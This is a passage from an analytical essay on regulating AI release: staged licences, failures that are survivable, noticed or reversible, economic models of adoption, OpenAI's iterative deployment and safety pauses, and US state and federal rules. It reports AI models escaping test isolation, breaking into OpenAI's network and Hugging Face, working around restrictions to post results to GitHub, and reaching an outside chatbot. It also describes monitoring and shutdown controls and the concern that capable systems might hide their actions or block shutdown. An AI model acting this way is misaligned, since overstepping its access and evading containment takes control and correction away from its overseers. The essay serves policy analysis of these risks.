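A forecast of improvement assumes that field data will lower the failure rate. In the original example, the worst outcome was a rate that stayed at 12 harms per million uses. If the system instead learned the wrong lesson, and the rate rose to 14 in the second 10 million uses and 16 in the third, it would cause 420 harms over 30 million uses. With no prospect of withdrawal, release would then break even only at a 71% chance of improvement, up from 55%. If a system that failed to improve were certain to be withdrawn after the first 10 million uses, the break-even chance would stay at 29%.

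An improvement credit therefore needs evidence that the system's training signal tracks harm. Predicting users' reactions is not enough. Meta's model of Love reactions predicted changes in those reactions across ten versions of its chatbot with a correlation of 0.95, but this shows only that the model tracked approval. For the scan-reading software, a suitable signal would be findings confirmed by independent radiologists. For a chatbot, a company might have experts judge a sample of difficult conversations, including some with vulnerable users, and check whether versions with higher user ratings also do better on that sample. A company that could not show such a link might still get an evidence credit for a locked system, because that system would not keep learning from a misleading signal.

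Dependence on a product threatens both credits, and it grows with use. Suppose the chance of timely withdrawal is 75% while a few hospitals are trying a product, but 25% once most have reorganised their staff around it. By the earlier formula, the chance of improvement needed for release rises from 38% to 50%. The regulator should therefore make its main decision before the product spreads, and a cap on exposure gives it more time to do so. The regulator can also require hospitals to keep staff who can work without the software, and require a chatbot company to give notice and help users move to another product. Without such measures, the regulator may be unable to use its power to withdraw a product.

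### How delay can entrench harm too

Refusing a licence doesn't remove the feedback loops in work that people already do. Doctors who believe that a group of patients cannot survive may withhold treatment, and the patients' deaths then seem to confirm the belief. Police sent officers to places with many recorded crimes, a practice known as hot spots policing, long before they had predictive software.

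Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing software with an older method, hot spots policing, in a simulation of Baltimore. Both developed bias through feedback. In some cases, the software sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies of other cities. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and, on average, less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it could become the worse method over a longer period. A city that rejected the software because of its feedback loop could therefore keep an older method with a similar loop and worse results, at least for the first year.

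Software can also be easier to correct than people's habits. A police force can apply Ensign and colleagues' correction to its records in an afternoon, but changing the assumptions of several thousand officers may take years. In medicine, *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes letting AI keep learning during adaptive clinical trials, which would test the model together with its users and its method of updating. This would let both the software and current practice change while researchers wait for a final answer.

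This is a strong argument against judging new systems by a standard that existing practice could not meet. It supports general release less well, because a trial can begin to replace a bad practice without making everyone depend on the replacement. For Baltimore, the simulation supports a short trial in a few districts, with corrected records and a comparison against hot spots policing. Because the software's bias grew faster, the city would need to repeat that comparison after the first year, even if the early results favoured the software.

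## Harms too severe to learn from

A short trial in a few police districts is a reasonable way to learn because its mistakes would be limited and the city could end it. Some AI failures don't allow this kind of learning. Early failures are safe to learn from only if they are survivable, noticed and reversible. A failure is *survivable* if the harm it does before anyone can respond is small enough for later improvement to make up for it. It is *noticed* if someone recognises it and traces it to the system in time to act. It is *reversible* if correcting the system or switching it off stops further harm. A fatal crash caused by a self-driving car is reversible in this sense if taking the fleet off the road prevents more crashes, even though the death is permanent.

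### The conditions applied to four failures

A driving error usually meets all three conditions. A robotaxi that misjudges a bus may kill someone, but the crash is hard to miss and the company can take its cars off the road the same day. The exception is a fault that an update spreads to a whole fleet. If 100,000 cars lost their brakes on the same morning, thousands of people could die before anyone worked out why. A company can reduce this danger by sending each update to a few hundred cars first.

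A mass misdiagnosis is hard to notice. Suppose hospitals use the same software to read 2 million scans a year, and an update makes it miss one more cancer per 1,000 scans. If the problem is found only two years later, through a cancer registry, the software will have missed 4,000 more cancers. A large independent audit that found the problem within a month would limit the number to about 170. Hospitals could call many of those patients back, although some cancers would have spread by then. A regulator can still accept the risk of learning from this kind of failure if the audit starts before the software is widely used.

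Help with a biological attack could fail all three conditions. If a chatbot gave someone crucial help in making a dangerous pathogen, the conversation might look like thousands of legitimate ones, and the attack might come months later with nothing to connect it to the chatbot. An infectious pathogen would keep spreading after the developer switched off the model. Developers can learn from harmless events instead, such as requests that their filters block or weaknesses that hired testers find. But a low count of such events could mean either that the safeguards work or that nobody has noticed them failing.

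Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Limited failures of containment have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls isolating them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. An internal service the models were using became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

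OpenAI noticed this failure and stopped it, but a more capable system might hide its actions or prevent its operators from shutting it down. As an AI agent becomes more skilled, its failures could become harder to notice and reverse, whereas a car does not get better at concealing crashes as its driving improves. A record of small, contained incidents is therefore weak evidence that the next one will also be small.

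### How a rare disaster outweighs a good learning curve

In the earlier example of lifetime harm, a system improves from 12 harms per million uses to 8 and then 5. Over 30 million uses, it prevents 50 harms compared with the baseline. Now suppose that every million uses also bring a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that harms a million people. With r for the ordinary failure rate, λ for the chance of disaster per million uses and L for the number of people harmed, the expected harm per million uses is

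r + λL

The possible disaster adds 100 to the expected harm, so the total falls from 112 to 105 as the system improves. This is a fall of only 6%, although the ordinary harm in the company's records would fall by 58%. The chance of a disaster over all 30 million uses is about 0.3%, so the records would almost certainly look good. But that chance adds about 3,000 expected harms, 60 times the number prevented by better performance.

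Release at least breaks even only if the chance of disaster over the 30 million uses is no more than 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 60,000 runs of 30 million uses, or 1.8 trillion uses, without a disaster. Prompt withdrawal greatly strengthened the case for release in the earlier examples, but here it cannot prevent the harm if the first serious failure is the disaster.

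An opponent of any technology could misuse this arithmetic by inventing a small probability and multiplying it by an enormous loss. A regulator therefore needs evidence that the system makes the disaster more likely. A safe experiment could provide some by comparing how well people plan a simulated attack with and without the system's help.

The regulator also has to count disasters that the system might prevent. If the system helped researchers remove a 1-in-100 chance of an epidemic harming a million people, it would prevent 10,000 expected harms, more than the 3,000 it adds. But the researchers might not need a general release for this. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI already restricts some advanced abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences to vetted users.

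### What the economic models assume

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, so the damage continues. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

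The best policy in this model is usually to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because industries that cannot switch back have more to lose. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. A uniform rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough, because the risks differ between industries.

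The key assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans instead assumes that people may learn about harms only through adoption. In that case, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption can be better because they discover problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible.

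An example, not from either paper, shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose an AI tool would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year, but has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would do $200 billion of permanent damage in its first year of full use. Adopting it everywhere at once would bring $10 billion in benefits that year and $20 billion in expected damage. If researchers would discover any flaw within a year anyway, waiting a year is better.

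If only use can reveal the flaw, waiting a year doesn't change the choice. Assuming damage is proportional to use, a trial covering 5% of users would bring $0.5 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected damage. After that expected loss of $0.5 billion, society could adopt the tool if it was safe, for an average gain of $9 billion a year.

The trial looks much worse if a single user could cause the whole disaster. If the damage would be $20 trillion however few people used the tool, even a 5% trial would carry an expected loss of $2 trillion. At $9 billion a year, the benefits would take more than 200 years to offset that loss. Gans's argument therefore suits harms that grow with use and stop when the system is withdrawn, such as most driving errors. It gives much less support to releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Waiting makes such a model safer only if researchers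 use the time to test it and build defences.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, examines what regulators can do about this uncertainty. It assumes that a developer learns about harms privately and that the regulator does not know what the developer might find out. The policy with the best guaranteed result lets the developer experiment freely up to a fixed limit. This supports a firm cap on exposure, though for severe harms the cap may also have to cover work before release.

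*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, assumes that tests can reveal an algorithm's effects on other people. Even then, it finds that requiring approval or tests alone does not produce the best outcome. Combining tests with liability for harm comes close to that outcome when tests are cheap, even if developers cannot pay for all the damage. This result is less reassuring for a disaster that tests cannot safely reproduce.

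*The AI Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Charles Jones, weighs faster growth against a risk of extinction, leaving out gradual learning about particular failures. The risk worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, even spectacular growth justifies only a small risk. People might accept more risk if AI also greatly reduced deaths from other causes, because they would then be weighing the lives AI could save against the lives it could end.

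### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach to learning from use *iterative deployment*. It releases a series of increasingly capable models, studies how people use each one and applies the lessons to the next. This was a change from 2019, when the company initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. According to OpenAI's *Ten years*, the new approach was controversial at first but has become the industry standard.

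The argument depends on gradual progress. If AI became powerful in one sudden jump, developers could only practise for that moment and treat earlier systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it now expects a continuous series of improvements, in which each system helps developers make the next one safe, and that under those conditions "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI accepts that future models may be too dangerous for general release. It might then limit access to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed and keep the AI itself in-house.

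Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the case for iterative deployment in *Our principles* in April 2026 (Altman, 2026). He calls the approach "one of the most important things we've figured out" and describes the worry about GPT-2 as misplaced. But he adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before continuing.

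OpenAI gave a more concrete defence that July, after problems with a model that could work alone for long periods. During an internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's messaging system. The model also had public instructions to submit results to GitHub, a website for sharing software, and it followed those instead, spending about an hour finding a way around its restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other researchers had already seen the result and used it. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous discovery either.

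OpenAI paused staff access to the model after incidents like this. It turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that examined whole sequences of actions. When engineers replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers need limited use, close monitoring and the ability to roll back a deployment.

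This is good evidence for learning from limited use when failures are survivable. It is weaker evidence for broad release, since OpenAI found and fixed these problems while only its own staff used the model. The company also chose which cases to replay and judged how serious the remaining failures were.

Gradual improvement in a model can make it abruptly more dangerous. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete about 11% of attacks. If its success rate rises to 95% per step, it will complete about 60%. Experience with the earlier model could give developers too little warning about the later one. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

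The GPT-2 example is also weaker than Altman suggests. A release with a 1% chance of disaster will be harmless 99 times out of 100, so a harmless outcome does not prove that the worry was misplaced. OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing models, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that the principles also serve to justify the company's business decisions. This interest does not make Altman's argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone outside the company to judge the evidence.

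OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to address the gravest risks before release. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

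### A staged scheme run by the developer

OpenAI described its current system on November 18, 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review examines the model and its safeguards. These safeguards include *alignment* (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and *classifiers* (programs that identify dangerous requests or actions).

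| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | A much wider range of users, tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

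OpenAI tightened the research stage after another escape. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

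The earlier two-week pause covered one kind of training for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI said that its largest planned training run would remain on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence about its safeguards.

Research on frontier models now stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. A central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the control system fails. If detection still took 15 minutes, the new system would stop an escape like September's in about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. This improvement depends on the monitor correctly identifying what the model is doing.

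The scheme has several features of a good staged licence, including limited early use, reviews between stages and a safe default when a control fails. It also shows that the number of users is a poor measure of exposure to severe harms. Staff use involves far fewer people than public release, but it gives the model access to OpenAI's source code and internal systems. A regulator would have to limit what a model can do and access, as well as how many people can use it.

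OpenAI still makes the decisions under its Preparedness Framework. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Outside experts test the most capable models before release but cannot block it. Under a public licence, someone who does not gain from the release would decide whether to allow it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or nuclear plant. An outside regulator would face the same difficulty.

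### What public approval would require before release

Several proposals would give a public authority the final decision on the most advanced models. They differ over how much a regulator can learn before release and what it can leave until later.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, many organisations shape how people use it, and nobody knows all the ways it might do harm. Some harms could also spread beyond the original user. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving tests, which could make approval more workable.

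Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) accepts many of these difficulties but would still require developers of the largest AI projects to get approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. The first approval matters because a model can do harm during development, as one later did in the Hugging Face break-in. That happened during a test, and a regulator that waited for a release application would have had no say over it.

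The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also draws on drug regulation in *Safe before sale* (2023). It wants developers of high-risk foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products depend on, to prove that their models are safe before putting them on the market. Oversight would continue throughout each model's life. AI Now, an American research institute, emphasises in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that approval makes companies produce information that regulators would otherwise lack. Companies have a strong reason to supply this information while they still need permission to sell.

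| Proposal | Needed before release | Left until after release |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and Ezell | Better tests and a clearer definition of the product, if approval is to work | Learning from experience with other AI rules |
| *Certified Safe* | Approval before training and again before deployment | Monitoring for problems that tests missed |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Proof of safety for high-risk foundation models | Continued evaluation and oversight |
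| AI Now | Evidence that companies would not otherwise produce | Further monitoring, when the regulator has less leverage |

None of these proposals would let monitoring after release replace evidence about the gravest dangers. A regulator can reasonably license a chatbot before knowing how often it gives poor travel advice, or a new scan reader before knowing whether it is slightly worse on one kind of scanner, if use is limited and someone is checking for errors. These failures can be mild enough to correct after release, and they can happen often enough to measure.

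Before release, the regulator should establish whether a model gives substantial help with a mass-casualty attack, whether its safeguards withstand determined misuse, and whether its operators can stop it. It also needs to know that the monitoring works, since every lesson from later use depends on it. Certainty is impossible, so the regulator has to rely on strong evidence from contained tests and on several independent protections. If a developer cannot supply that evidence, restricting access or refusing release is safer than accepting a promise to fix the problem later.

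### What American law requires

As of December 2026, no US state requires a licence for a frontier model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Singer and colleagues explain that the law is meant to resolve an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in bad rules but waiting leaves people exposed. California therefore collects evidence now to inform stronger rules later. This is a sensible way to learn from small incidents, but a report filed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

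New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can show whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but it does not let the state approve or block each release.

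The federal government's pre-release reviews are voluntary. An executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

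In July, officials were negotiating the details of the framework with AI companies, seeking to set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could access advanced models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear late that month which models the framework would cover and whether it would be truly voluntary.

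The White House finished its AI framework by the August 1 deadline but refused to disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the framework's tests would examine models' hacking abilities. The tests could reveal one severe danger before release, but nobody outside the process can check how demanding they are or whether they cover other dangers.

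The framework was also going to exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models may be less capable, but cost is an unreliable guide to danger, and nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copies. If such a model could do severe harm, reviewing it before release would matter more than it would for a model the developer can switch off.

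In September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework's publication. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview that bigger companies received. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the text on September 10. The review gives officials a chance to find a danger early, but because it is voluntary, a developer that disagrees with them can still release the model unless another law stops it.
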